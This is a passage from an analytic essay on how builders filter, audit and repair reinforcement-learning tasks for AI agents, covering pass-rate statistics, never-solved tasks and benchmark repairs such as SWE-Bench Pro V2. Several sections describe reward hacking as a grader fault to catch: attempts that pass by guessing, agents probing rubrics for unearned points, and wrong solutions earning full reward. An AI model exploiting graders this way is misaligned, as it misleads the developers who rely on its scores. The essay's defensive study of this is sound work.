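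Filters that cut only one end did worse than no filter, with averages from 23.8 to 25.9. Bae and colleagues take this as evidence that training needs a balance between rewarding good attempts and penalising bad ones. But one of these filters removed only the groups in which every attempt failed, which contribute nothing anyway, and it still did worse than no filter, at 24.9. Noise is probably part of the reason. The small model's scores on the AIME competition benchmark move in steps of about 3.3 points, as they would on a test of 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points there means three more problems solved. Differences of a point or so mean little, but the overall benefit is credible because scores rose steadily across the balanced filters in both the small model and the larger one.

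The filters also saved training steps. With the tightest one, the model overtook plain GRPO's best validation result in fewer than half the steps. But the step count overstates the saving because it ignores the attempts thrown away. With 16 attempts, only groups with seven, eight or nine successes fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and even a problem with a true pass rate of 50% misses that range 45% of the time. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict filter can make training take longer overall.

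Discarding finished attempts wastes more time on work tasks than on mathematics. An attempt at a coding task can take a quarter of an hour, and Du and colleagues report that their training process spent 41% of its time waiting for attempts under one coding agent and 66% under another. Builders of agent tasks therefore usually filter them before training starts.

Screening tasks once before training seems to work less well than screening them throughout, at least in mathematics. When Bae and colleagues kept only tasks with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 in the starting model's attempts, the average score was 26.3, the same as with no filter. The average was 28.4 when they screened with a larger outside model and 29.8 when they screened with the current policy at every step. Pass rates change as the policy learns, so some builders re-measure them and retire tasks during training.

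### Rules in use in 2026

Published rules for agent tasks vary a good deal. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate desktop and web programs, describes the most direct one, which is to sample the policy itself before GRPO training and select the tasks on which its outcomes differ.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, sample a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. They generate tasks that require an agent to combine several software tools, and they build each task at four scales, each with more data to search than the last. The model makes eight attempts at every scale, and they keep a task only if the pass rate is above 0 and below 0.8 at all four. This removed 35 of 250 tasks.

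*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) filters computer-use tasks by having a "teacher", Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt them. A program and a model that looks at the final screen each score every attempt. If both scores are zero every time, the pipeline removes the task as "plausibly unsolvable". It keeps only some of the tasks that the teacher solves on the first try. When the two scores disagree, it sends the task back to get a better grader.

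Reflection used several rules to screen tasks for Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines difficulty relative to the model being trained, but much of the screening relied on other models. The table lists these rules alongside the minimum solve rates that Barber and Denain's interviewees named.

| Source and kind of task | Whose attempts count | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| *NorthCUA Technical Report*, computer use | The policy | Select tasks with differing outcomes |
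| Li and colleagues, tool use | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Keep 1 to 6 successes in 8 attempts at all four scales; 35 of 250 tasks removed |
| Wang and colleagues, computer use | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Remove if never solved, thin out if solved at once; 1,278 tasks removed, 32,112 left |
| Du and colleagues, coding | Qwen3.6-27B | Keep 1 to 3 successes in 4 attempts; 21,681 tasks cut to 2,699 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, terminal | A strong model | Remove if it fails in all of k attempts |
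| *Beam Model Technical Report*, web search | A strong and a weak model | Keep if the strong model's rate is at least 12.5 points higher, or the weak model's is zero |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, mathematics and science | The policy's first version | Remove if it often succeeds with little reasoning |
| Barber and Denain, various | Not specified | At least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts |

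The share of tasks removed ranges from about 4% for the computer-use teacher screen to 88% for Du and colleagues. Much of this range reflects differences in the starting pools. In Du and colleagues' unscreened pool, Qwen3.6-27B never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%, so it solved only about one in seven some of the time. A policy with the same results would waste roughly six out of seven groups. This is the best practical argument for filtering, although it doesn't show whether filtered tasks produce better software agents.

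The interviewees' minimum of 2–3% is far below the 20% or 30% that works best in the mathematics experiments, partly because professional tasks are expensive and builders are reluctant to discard them, whereas mathematics problems are plentiful. Group size also matters, because with 64 attempts instead of eight, a task with a 2% pass rate produces a mixed group 73% of the time. Requiring at least one success in 64 attempts is also partly a way to show that the task is possible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero was acceptable if a second person had solved the task blind.

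### Whose attempts the filter counts

Builders often describe two different kinds of filter as difficulty filtering. One samples the policy to measure how useful a task is for training that policy at that moment, and the other samples a stronger solver to measure whether the task is solvable. A task can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose the builder repairs the March task by adding an email from the sales desk and a note on how the company records small bank fees. A strong model now passes in seven of eight attempts, and the much weaker policy passes in one of eight. Li and colleagues' upper limit, applied to the strong model, would drop the task as too easy. But the task suits the policy well, because if the policy's true pass rate is one in eight, a group of its attempts will include both passes and failures about two-thirds of the time. An upper limit on a stronger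 solver's pass rate makes sense only as a guess about which tasks will soon be too easy for the policy.

*ProgAgent* also shows the opposite error, which is keeping tasks that the model being trained never solves. A DeepSeek model screened the tasks by writing short programs that call the tools, and every task passed at all four scales. Li and colleagues then trained much weaker Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. When these models had to call the tools directly, one at a time, they earned no reward at the three larger scales, so Li and colleagues trained the direct-calling version on the smallest scale alone.

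Du and colleagues had a milder form of the problem. They screened tasks with Qwen3.6-27B but trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an older model from the same family. Although every task they kept had produced both successes and failures in screening, 44.7% of groups still had equal rewards in the first pass through the data with the OpenHands coding agent.

A stronger solver's failures are better evidence of a faulty task than the policy's failures. If a small policy fails a task 64 times, the obvious explanation is that the policy is weak. A fault in the task is more plausible when one of the best available models fails that many times, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible.

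Reflection's comparison of two models on search questions tries to get more information from the same attempts. If the weak model does better than the strong one, the reference answer may be wrong in a plausible way, so that better research leads away from it. However, the rule keeps every question that the weak model never answers correctly, even if the strong model never does either, so other checks are needed to remove impossible questions. A question can also easily pass by luck. If both models have a true pass rate of 50% and make eight attempts each, the strong one will come out at least 12.5 points ahead 40% of the time.

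A pass rate doesn't show why attempts passed. If a policy passes the unrepaired March task one time in five by guessing "advance payment", 83% of its groups will contain both passes and failures, so a filter that selects for mixed outcomes will usually keep the task.

### How often a short test is wrong

A measured pass rate is an estimate from a handful of attempts, and for hard tasks it is a poor one. The chance of seeing no success at all in n attempts is (1 − p)^n:

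| True pass rate | No success in 4 | No success in 8 | No success in 64 | No success in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 53% | 28% |
| 2% | 92% | 85% | 27% | 8% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A builder who makes eight attempts at each task and drops those without a success will lose 85% of the tasks that the model solves 2% of the time, and 43% of those it solves 10% of the time. Even after 64 attempts, more than a quarter of the tasks with a 2% pass rate will have no successes. At the 95% confidence level, eight straight failures are compatible with any true pass rate up to 31%, and 64 straight failures with any rate up to 4.6%.

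Testing each task only a few times also lets some very hard tasks through. Among 1,000 tasks with a true pass rate of 2%, about 78 will be solved at least once in four attempts. Each of these has a measured pass rate of at least 25%, so it looks like a task of medium difficulty. When most of the pool is very hard, these tasks can make up much of what the filter keeps, and they probably account for some of the equal-reward groups in Du and colleagues' first pass.

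Requiring a task to pass at several scales makes it more likely to be removed by chance. Suppose DeepSeek solves a task exactly half the time at each of Li and colleagues' four scales. In eight attempts at one scale, the task has about a 4% chance of failing the rule by getting no successes or more than six. Across four scales, it has a 15% chance of failing at least once. If all 250 candidates had been like this, chance alone would have removed about 37, and the real filter removed 35. The candidates surely differed in difficulty, but the 35 removals still shouldn't be read as a count of unsuitable tasks.

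More attempts reduce these errors but use more compute. A builder who only needs to know whether a task is solvable can stop at the first valid success. With a limit of 64 attempts, this takes about ten attempts on average for a task with a 10% pass rate and about 36 for one with a 2% pass rate. Stopping early gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate, so it suits a solvability check better than a filter with upper and lower limits.

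Training results confirm that labels based on few attempts make hard tasks look more hopeless than they are. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each problem contributed to training in groups of eight. On average, problems labelled hard contributed on 2.14 steps per run, those labelled learnable on 3.13, and those labelled easy on 5.26. Filtering by these labels would therefore have discarded hard problems that each provided about two-thirds as much signal as a learnable one.

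A model's low starting solve rate can also rise with training on other tasks. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), a small model made 64 attempts at each of 128 household tasks in a text-based game and never solved 40 of them. After 150 steps of GRPO training on other tasks, it solved 27 of those 40 at least once in four tries.

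## The view that valid tasks no model solves should be kept

A filter that requires at least one success also removes work that people can do and models can't do yet. Suppose the builder repairs the March task and then extends it to the wholesaler's whole year, with twelve bank statements and a few errors that only surface months later. No model passes in 64 attempts, but a second accountant with the same files gets every balance right. The task is valid, and the models' failures show what they still have to learn. Dropping such tasks would limit the training set to work that some existing model can already do occasionally, which is a problem for a developer who wants to build a better model than the one used for screening.

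One person Barber and Denain interviewed suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable after some training.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument mathematically. It measures whether a model can solve a problem at all by pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p, pass@256 is 1 − (1 − p)^256. If p is one in eight, pass@256 is already so close to 1 that further training can barely raise it. If p is 0.1%, pass@256 is 23%, and doubling p raises it to 40%. So the model can probably already solve a problem that yields even one success in a group of eight attempts, and most of the room for improvement is in problems that yield none.

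They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on problems it had just failed eight times. Its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. Their finished method, which gives such problems most of the weight, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems, and on the other three benchmarks the method stayed within half a point of the starting level.

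Three things limit what this implies for never-solved tasks. Eight failures in a row are common even on a task with a 10% pass rate, so many of the problems were rarely solved rather than never solved. The method also has to replace GRPO's scoring with a fixed penalty for every failure, because GRPO gives no training signal when every attempt in a group gets the same score. Finally, the method lowers first-try accuracy, which matters to the wholesaler, who needs one correct workbook rather than one correct attempt among 256. On OlympiadBench, the model was right on the first try 37.1% of the time, against 39.6% with GRPO.

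### Showing that a task is possible

Tasks that models fail often have serious faults, so a builder who wants to keep a task no model has solved needs evidence that it works. The most direct evidence is a blind solve, which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for. A second expert attempts the task using only the instruction and the files, and the builder grades the result like any other attempt.

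On the original March task, a careful outsider would score eight points and fail, even though the reference solution passes. Seeing this, the builder would notice the missing phone call and the unwritten fee rule.

The expert should come from outside the wholesaler. A colleague from its own finance team would post the fee to office expenses out of habit and might remember the customer's advance payment, so the faulty task would pass. The expert also needs to work under the agent's conditions, because a solve by someone who can phone the sales desk doesn't show that an agent without that option could do the task. Experts make mistakes too, so a failed blind solve doesn't prove that the task is faulty, and the builder has to look at which criteria the expert missed and why.

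Blind solving a hard task can cost less than sampling a model on it. A four-hour solve at $80 an hour costs $320, whereas 64 model attempts cost $480 at Erdil and colleagues' figure of $7.50 each. Blind solving costs more for a job that takes an expert a week.

Builders can also have two experts write reference solutions independently, then compare the two. This works best when there is one right answer, such as a bank balance. Two good market reports may have hardly a sentence in common, so the builder would have to grade both against the rubric instead. Agreement is weaker evidence if both experts learned the same mistaken rule.

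A stronger model can also help distinguish hard tasks from faulty ones. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, attempt each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems 64 times. It never solved 147 of them. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 136 of those 147, so most of the never-solved problems in this collection were too hard for the small model rather than faulty. The other 11 could be faulty or even harder.

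Checking solvability with a stronger model costs little, but a developer training the best model available has no stronger one to use, so people have to certify most of these tasks. A stronger model can also pass by guessing or by exploiting a weak grader, so somebody should read the successful attempt.

### Getting to a first success

Even under plain GRPO, a policy may learn to solve tasks it had never solved by training on others, but how often that happens varies widely. Zhu and Han trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on all 2,000 problems, including the 147. By around step 400, the model solved roughly a quarter of the 147 at least once in eight attempts. That share then stopped rising, and at step 1,200 the model still failed all eight attempts on more than 75% of them. By contrast, the small model in the household game solved 27 of the 40 tasks it had never solved after GRPO training on other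 tasks.

The most likely reason is that household tasks resemble one another. The game has only six types of task, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere, so practice on one task helps with others. A competition problem may require an idea that no other problem uses. Bank reconciliations are probably more like the household tasks.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested which related tasks help a model learn a task it never solves. Their puzzle asks the model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one branch. A small model never solved the hard version, which has ten branches of ten points each. It still never did after training with any of four methods, including ones that reward intermediate steps or encourage varied attempts. When they added an equal number of puzzles with five branches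 of five points each, the model learned to solve the hard version too, using ordinary training.

Adding other easy puzzles didn't help. When the puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When the branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. So an easier task has to require the same method as the hard one. For the year-long reconciliation, a single quarter with an error that surfaces a month later might work. Twelve separate months without such errors would teach the policy to treat each month alone.

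Builders can also reveal part of the answer. Zhu and Han split DeepSeek's solutions into steps and put some of them in the prompt. With no steps revealed, the model solved 2.2% of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts. That rose to 34.0% with the first quarter of the steps and 85.4% with all of them. During training, each visit to a problem revealed a random number of steps, up to a maximum. If at least half the attempts succeeded with fewer steps than the maximum, the lower number became the new maximum. The maximum never went back up. By the end of training, about 60% of visits revealed no steps.

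The model trained this way on 128 never-solved problems averaged 47.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3% for GRPO on all 2,000 problems and 36.8% for the untrained model. The method needed fewer problems but saved no computation, because both runs lasted 1,200 steps. If the stated batch size of 128 counts problems, the model made about 9,600 attempts at each one. That many attempts are affordable for short mathematics answers, but at $7.50 each they would cost $72,000 per task. Zhu and Han did not test the method on agent tasks.

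Tasks made from finished work have an advantage here because they usually come with a reference solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts attempts at mathematics problems partway through the reference solution and provides less of it over time, but this can't help a model that is unable to follow the reference's approach. *Reuse your FLOPs* instead starts from successful attempts saved from earlier sampling or training.

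But finished work often preserves only the result. A pull request contains the repaired lines but not the search that led to them. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) addresses this by showing the original repair to a teacher model and training the policy, which does not see the repair, to match the teacher's choices. The policy's first-attempt success rate rose from 9.6% to 12.4%, compared with 10.4% under GRPO alone. Training in stages, first on finding the fault, then on reproducing it and finally on repairing it, did even better.

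The older method is supervised training, in which the policy learns to copy a stronger model's complete solutions before reinforcement learning begins. In a blog post about their study, Prakash and Buvanesh call this method widely used and report that it helped on their puzzle, but they warn that it ties later training to the kind of solution copied. In Zhu and Han's study, copying DeepSeek's solutions to the same 128 problems raised the average score only to 39.8%.

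Failures may contain some information. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, found that failed answers to problems the model would soon solve showed more uncertainty near the beginning. Their method penalises failures with this early uncertainty more heavily, because the policy can still change course at that point, and it raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024. The "never-solved" label was also unstable in their data. With 64 attempts per problem, about 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved over a short stretch of training, and about 116 went from solved to unsolved.

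### TriGRPO

TriGRPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, is designed to get more out of rare successes on tasks with many steps. It works as follows:

1. The policy starts eight attempts at a task.
2. When an attempt succeeds, the system stores the situations it passed through and the action it took in each.
3. When another attempt reaches one of those situations and is about to act differently, the system creates a branch that takes the successful action. The policy continues the branch on its own.
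4. Training compares the branch's result with that of the attempt it split from, and also teaches the policy to imitate the inserted action.
5. Training compares every unguided attempt with past results on the same task and on tasks of the same type.

The branching needs a success on the same task, so it can't begin on a never-solved one. In a group of eight failures, only the comparison with past results has any effect. Suppose heating tasks succeed 40% of the time and the policy's first eight attempts at one of them all fail. TriGRPO's formula averages the two records to get an expected success rate of 20%. Another failure falls below that rate, so training discourages it. After 80 failures, the expected rate is under 4% and training barely discourages another failure. The effect is also the same for all eight attempts in a group, so it can't favour the one that came closest to succeeding.

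Even so, this comparison contributed most of the method's gain. Removing it lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 93.8% to 81.9%, while removing the credit for branches lowered it only to 89.8%.

To see what happens to hard tasks, the study used the untrained model's 64 unguided trials to label each of the 128 household tasks. Besides the 40 with no success, it singled out 24 "very hard" ones with one to three successes. After 150 training steps, the model made four unguided trials at each task:

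| Successes in the 64 starting trials | Tasks | Solved at least once: GRPO | Solved at least once: TriGRPO | Solved in all four: GRPO | Solved in all four: TriGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 8 | 14 |
| None | 40 | 27 | 36 | 7 | 17 |

With so few tasks, the rise from 8 to 14 could be partly luck, but the rise from 7 to 17 among the never-solved tasks is harder to explain by luck.

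All 128 tasks were held out of training, so the model improved on them without practising them. This is good evidence that 64 failures today don't predict failure after training, and so that nobody should write off a task permanently on that basis. It isn't evidence that training on never-solved tasks helps. TriGRPO also needs an environment that it can return to an earlier state and in which different attempts reach exactly the same situation. Both conditions are easy to meet in a household game and much less likely to hold when an agent edits a long report.

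### Prefix Sampling

Prefix Sampling, the method in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), starts new attempts at a task from parts of the policy's own earlier ones. The policy first makes eight attempts. If only one or two succeed, the system repeats the first actions of a successful attempt in a fresh environment and lets the policy continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it repeats the beginning of a failed attempt, so the policy has to recover from a bad start. The system adjusts the length of the repeated part to keep the new pass rate near 50%, and the policy gets no credit in training for the repeated actions.

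For instance, if one attempt in eight passed the year-long reconciliation, the next group of attempts might start from August, with the first seven months already reconciled.

The method shortened training on coding tasks. A 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary run's best score on SWE-bench Verified after 66 hours instead of 133, then peaked at 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary run. A 32-billion-parameter model took 173 hours instead of 268. In a mathematics run, the head start made hard problems easier, and those with one success in eight attempts had an average pass rate of 48.5% after it.

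Prefix Sampling discards groups with no success, so it does nothing for a task the model never solves. It helps with tasks that a short screening would wrongly label as never solved. A task with a 2% pass rate produces a success in about 15% of groups of eight, and Prefix Sampling can then use each success to start a much more informative group. Hard tasks account for only part of the reduction in training steps. In a mathematics test, ordinary training took 211 steps to reach its best training score. Applying Prefix Sampling only to the mostly failed groups cut this to 186, and applying it to the mostly successful groups as well cut it to 110.

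Some methods for coding agents are designed to produce a first success on tasks where the model has none. *FC-SWE* (2026) follows each failure with a new attempt that starts from clean code but includes information about the failure. *SPROUT* (2026) returns to a promising point in a failed attempt, uses feedback from the grader to write a corrected next step, and lets the policy continue from there. Both methods depend on informative and correct feedback, so they help little when a task's grader is faulty.

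### The cost of training on nothing

Without such help, attempts at never-solved tasks cost money and give the policy no training signal. Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, which looked from the outside like a slow start. The task was far beyond the base model, there was no easier version to start from, and every group consisted entirely of failures.

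Verma fixed the problem by switching to an easier task and raising the difficulty gradually, and now checks that early groups contain mixed results before trusting a run. Verma also advises deciding in advance how many steps a run with no successes may take before it is stopped. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning "can only amplify what the model already does sometimes".

In another of Verma's experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 20 of 30 mathematics problems within 64 attempts before training and 19 afterwards. The ten it had missed stayed unsolved. Verma notes that thirty problems is a small test, and Chen and colleagues did see some problems with no success in 256 attempts become solvable during ordinary training, but they saw more solvable problems become unsolvable.

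The failed run is strong evidence against training only on tasks the model can't do, but much weaker evidence against keeping a few of them in a larger pool, because the cost depends on how many there are. About 7% of Zhu and Han's problems were never solved, compared with 72.7% of the coding tasks that Du and colleagues screened. At $60 for a group of eight attempts, one pass through 1,000 tasks would spend about $4,400 on never-solved tasks at the first rate and $43,600 at the second. Some of those tasks may only need a higher limit on response length. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) cut one model's share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6% by allowing longer responses.

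Dropping never-solved tasks is the better choice for a short run of a small model under plain GRPO, particularly when they make up most of the pool or nobody has shown that they can be solved. Keeping them makes sense once someone has certified them and the policy has some way to reach a first success, through related tasks, partial solutions or a long enough run. The builder can hold them in reserve rather than sample them at every step. If the year-long reconciliation has passed a blind solve and the pool also contains single-quarter reconciliations, an occasional $60 test costs little compared with the hundreds or thousands of dollars spent making the task.

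## The view that tasks should be audited and repaired

A pass rate measures how often the grader accepts an attempt, but not whether it accepts the right work. Running more attempts can't show whether it does, because the same grader scores all of them. Some builders therefore want to examine the task itself. They compare what the grader rewards with what a solver can learn from the instruction and files, repair the task if the two don't match, and discard it if the repair fails.

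The argument for auditing and repairing tasks is strongest for faulty tasks that a difficulty filter would keep, such as the unrepaired March task, which a policy can sometimes pass by guessing. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited a large collection of coding tasks and concluded that builders have to check the rewards themselves.

### A missing rounding rule

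Suppose the builder of the March task has added the sales desk's email and the note on small bank fees, but has missed another fault. The wholesaler's accountants round every amount to the nearest dollar before adding, and this rule appears in neither the instruction nor the files. The source files record cents, which the figures so far have left out. The ledger balance is $212,480.40 and the unrecorded receipt is $1,900.40. Rounding first gives a corrected balance of $214,605, while adding the exact amounts gives $214,605.80, which rounds to $214,606. The rubric gives its four points for the balance only if the answer is exactly $214,605.

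The accountant's workbook still earns ten points, but an attempt that works in cents earns six and fails. Other attempts round early by default and pass. Because the group contains both passes and failures, GRPO trains the policy to round early, which makes totals less accurate.

An auditor can find the fault without knowing the right answer by looking for each of the rubric's requirements in the instruction and the files. The auditor can then confirm the fault by preparing a correct workbook in cents and seeing whether the grader rejects it.

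The builder could then add the rounding rule to the instruction, put it in the company's accounting notes, or accept any balance within a dollar of $214,605. Accepting a range is the best repair here, because the manager who asked for the reconciliation wouldn't care about a one-dollar difference, and leaving out any of the three ledger corrections would change the balance by at least $45. The builder should then retest the accountant's workbook, the empty run and the workbook in cents, because a repair can introduce new faults.

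### Beam's checks on coding tasks

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection audited its coding tasks in three stages. First, Reflection used judging models to check each task's problem statement, reference solution and tests together for statements that gave away the solution or depended on missing attachments, and for tests that would reject an equivalent solution. Reflection rewrote the statements it could repair and checked them again.

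In the second stage, the judges did not see the reference solution. A reader who knows the answer can fill gaps in the instruction without noticing. The judges considered whether the problem statement and visible code revealed every tested requirement, whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. Each question went to three independent model calls, and one negative judgement was enough to reject the task.

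This strict rule catches more faults but also discards more good tasks. If each call has a 40% chance of catching a certain fault, three calls will catch it 78% of the time. But if each call wrongly flags a sound task 3% of the time, nine calls will reject 24% of sound tasks. Both figures assume that the calls err independently. Calls to the same model probably make some of the same mistakes, so both effects are likely to be smaller in practice.

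The third stage used two agents that could run code. The "ambiguity judge" looked for requirements in the tests that the problem statement and the codebase didn't justify. Where practical, it wrote a different solution that was consistent with everything a solver could see and ran the tests on it. If that solution failed, Reflection had a concrete example of the fault and didn't have to rely on a model's opinion.

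The second agent judged whether the tests were strong enough. Before looking at them, it listed every requirement it could find in the prompt and the starting code. It then checked whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tried to write incomplete or incorrect solutions that passed. It counted a shortcut only if a solver could discover it without seeing the hidden tests. Reflection discarded every task that failed these checks.

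### Two judges for one report

A report or a spreadsheet has no test suite, so Reflection had agents attack its office tasks. Some agents saw the rubric and looked for ways to earn points without doing the work. Others saw only what the policy would see, and their attempts exposed ambiguities, missing information and unintended shortcuts.

Two judges then read the same finished documents. One scored them against the rubric, and the other assessed whether they achieved the task's professional purpose. The first judge would fail the workbook in cents and the second would pass it, which suggests that the rubric is too narrow. If a workbook met every criterion but its explanations were invented, the first judge would pass it and the second would fail it, which suggests that the rubric is too easy to exploit. The second judge is also a model and answers a vaguer question, so a disagreement justifies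 inspecting the task but doesn't prove that it is faulty.

Reflection added an extra check for tasks written by models. An agent built each task around a real professional document and had up to ten rounds to satisfy eight automatic checks and nine criteria scored by a judge. The agent and the judge belonged to the same model family, so Reflection used a different model family to vote on the accepted tasks. Three votes covered five kinds of defect, and about 42% of the tasks passed.

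The survival rate alone doesn't show whether the first judge missed many defects or the second family was too strict. But random false alarms probably explain only a small part of the losses. Suppose a task fails when two of the three votes report the same defect, and each vote has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting any given defect. If the errors are independent, voting would reject about 13% of sound tasks, far below the actual rejection rate of 58%.

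Repeated revision may be part of the problem. In *Good Benchmarks*, which draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Bercovich (2026) warns that people who keep revising tasks to satisfy an AI reviewer end up with artificial tasks that meet every criterion. A judge from a different model family that was not used in those revisions is a sensible safeguard.

### Repairing only the faulty part

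Most of Beam's coding audits removed tasks, but repair can save a large share of a collection. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates command-line tasks from written procedures for AI agents. When a task fails validation, the system uses the record of the run to trace the failure to the environment, the reference solution, the tests or the instruction. It repairs only that part, then repeats the whole validation from a clean start, for up to five rounds.

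| Result of validation in *FACET* | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Valid at first | 2,856 |
| Recovered by repair | 3,222 |
| Discarded | 1,368 |
| Total | 7,446 |

Repair recovered 70% of the tasks that had failed and more than doubled the size of the final collection. A task counts as valid here if the environment builds, the reference solution passes and the untouched environment fails. A repaired task can meet all three conditions and still be unfair to a solver whose approach differs from the reference solution.

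That validity test may favour unfair graders. In a comparison on 100 shared starting points, 46% of tasks were valid at first when a model wrote the tests after seeing the reference solution, against 24% when it wrote the tests first. Bercovich writes that a common reason tests reject other correct work is that the author built them backwards from their own answer. Shi and colleagues try to limit this by testing the final state of the environment instead of the exact commands used.

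The builder should also leave a task alone when the model is at fault, or they will keep simplifying it until the model passes. *WorkGenesis* (2026), which builds office tasks, attributes each unmet rubric item to the agent, the rubric or the task. It records the agent's failures without acting on them, rewrites criteria that are too strict or ambiguous, and changes the request or an attachment if information is missing. On the March task, a missed typing error would count as the agent's failure, the rounding rule as a fault in the rubric, and the missing phone call as a fault in the task. *GraphForge* (2026) has a strong model attempt each office task once, then gives the result to a revision agent that changes only the faulty parts. If the request stays the same, the system regrades the old attempt instead of running a new one.

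Strict checks on repairs leave fewer repaired tasks. Zhang and colleagues accepted only 184 of 588 attempts to add a missing requirement, but in one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven in eight tries.

Weak tests can also be repaired. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write plausible wrong solutions to 17,861 coding tasks whose reference solutions already passed. On 5,351 of them, a wrong solution earned the full reward. The first audit kept 7,500 tasks, 1,233 of them with rewritten problem statements, and a later stage strengthened 4,909 of the 5,351 weak test suites. Every new check had to follow from the problem statement or established behaviour, and the reference solution still had to pass. When they trained a small model on 4,889 of these tasks, the stronger tests gave better results on SWE-bench Verified at every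 step they compared. Most of their comparisons use a single run per version, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Rebuilding SWE-Bench Pro

After OpenAI found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken, Scale AI, which built the benchmark, and Reflection revised it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision, which is the most thorough published repair of coding tasks. Both companies have an interest in the benchmark's reputation, but their methods go well beyond rerunning the reference solutions.

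After an earlier round of corrections, one model compared each instruction with its tests and reference solution. Another analysed the failed attempts of four agent setups to determine whether the agent or the task was at fault. The first audit flagged 161 tasks and the second added 39. Engineers then ruled on every flag, on the principle that an instruction must state any behaviour the tests check but not how the reference solution achieves it.

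They did not loosen tests to fit an instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measures. They usually discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. Builders of training tasks have less reason to be so strict, since they don't need scores to stay comparable between versions.

Each repaired instruction then went to a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution. To check the instruction itself, the engineer wrote a solution from the new text, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

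One of the repairs is much like the March task. An agent had to list the applications on a Mac, and the instruction led agents to report one as "Sample.app". The hidden test checked for "Sample", because the reference solution removed the ".app" ending. No agent had solved the original version. After the engineers added the rule about removing the ending to the instruction, all five systems that tried the task solved it.

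The new version has 642 of the original 731 tasks. Dan and colleagues count each changed or discarded task under its main fault:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement that the instruction didn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests that missed part of the work or checked incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction that gave away the solution | 18 | 4 |
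| Instruction that contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks in this table make up 66% of the benchmark, but they weren't necessarily all broken. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as running only the relevant tests so the grader wouldn't run out of memory.

The best system now solves 99.4% of the tasks, and at least one system solves each of them. That is good evidence that the remaining tasks are possible, but it also means that a leading model could learn very little from most of them. Bercovich reports that tasks sometimes go from very hard to very easy once someone fixes a bug, which suggests that the bug made them hard. Builders should therefore measure pass rates after repairing a task, since earlier measurements may reflect the bug.

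### Publishing labels

Teams that can't repair tens of thousands of tasks can still tell users what may be wrong with each one. The *SWE-rebench V2* pipeline first removes tasks with unclear problem statements, keeping a task only if three models all find its statement adequate. This reduced 41,349 tasks to 32,079. One of those models then labels each remaining task as sound or gives it one of seven fault codes. The faults include tests that require a name the statement never mentions and essential information that is behind a link.

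Labels let users choose which tasks to keep based on the agent they are training. For example, tasks that depend on links can be dropped for an agent without web access but kept for a browsing agent. *SWE-rebench V2* suggests starting with clean tasks and adding noisier ones later, but leaves it to future work to test whether this improves training.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the models that assign them. To choose a judge for unclear statements, the project compared models' judgments with those of the developers who had reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI. With the prompt the project adopted, the developers had also found 83% of the model's flagged statements underspecified, but the model caught only 10% of all the statements the developers had flagged. A different prompt caught 40%, but only 66% of its flags matched the developers' judgments.

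Rejecting a task when any of three models flags it should catch more unclear statements, but if each model catches 10% of them, all three can catch at most 30%. Some of the missed statements may not have serious problems, because the comparison used the harshest of three developers' ratings. Even so, passing a judge like this is weak evidence that a task is sound.

### Errors and costs

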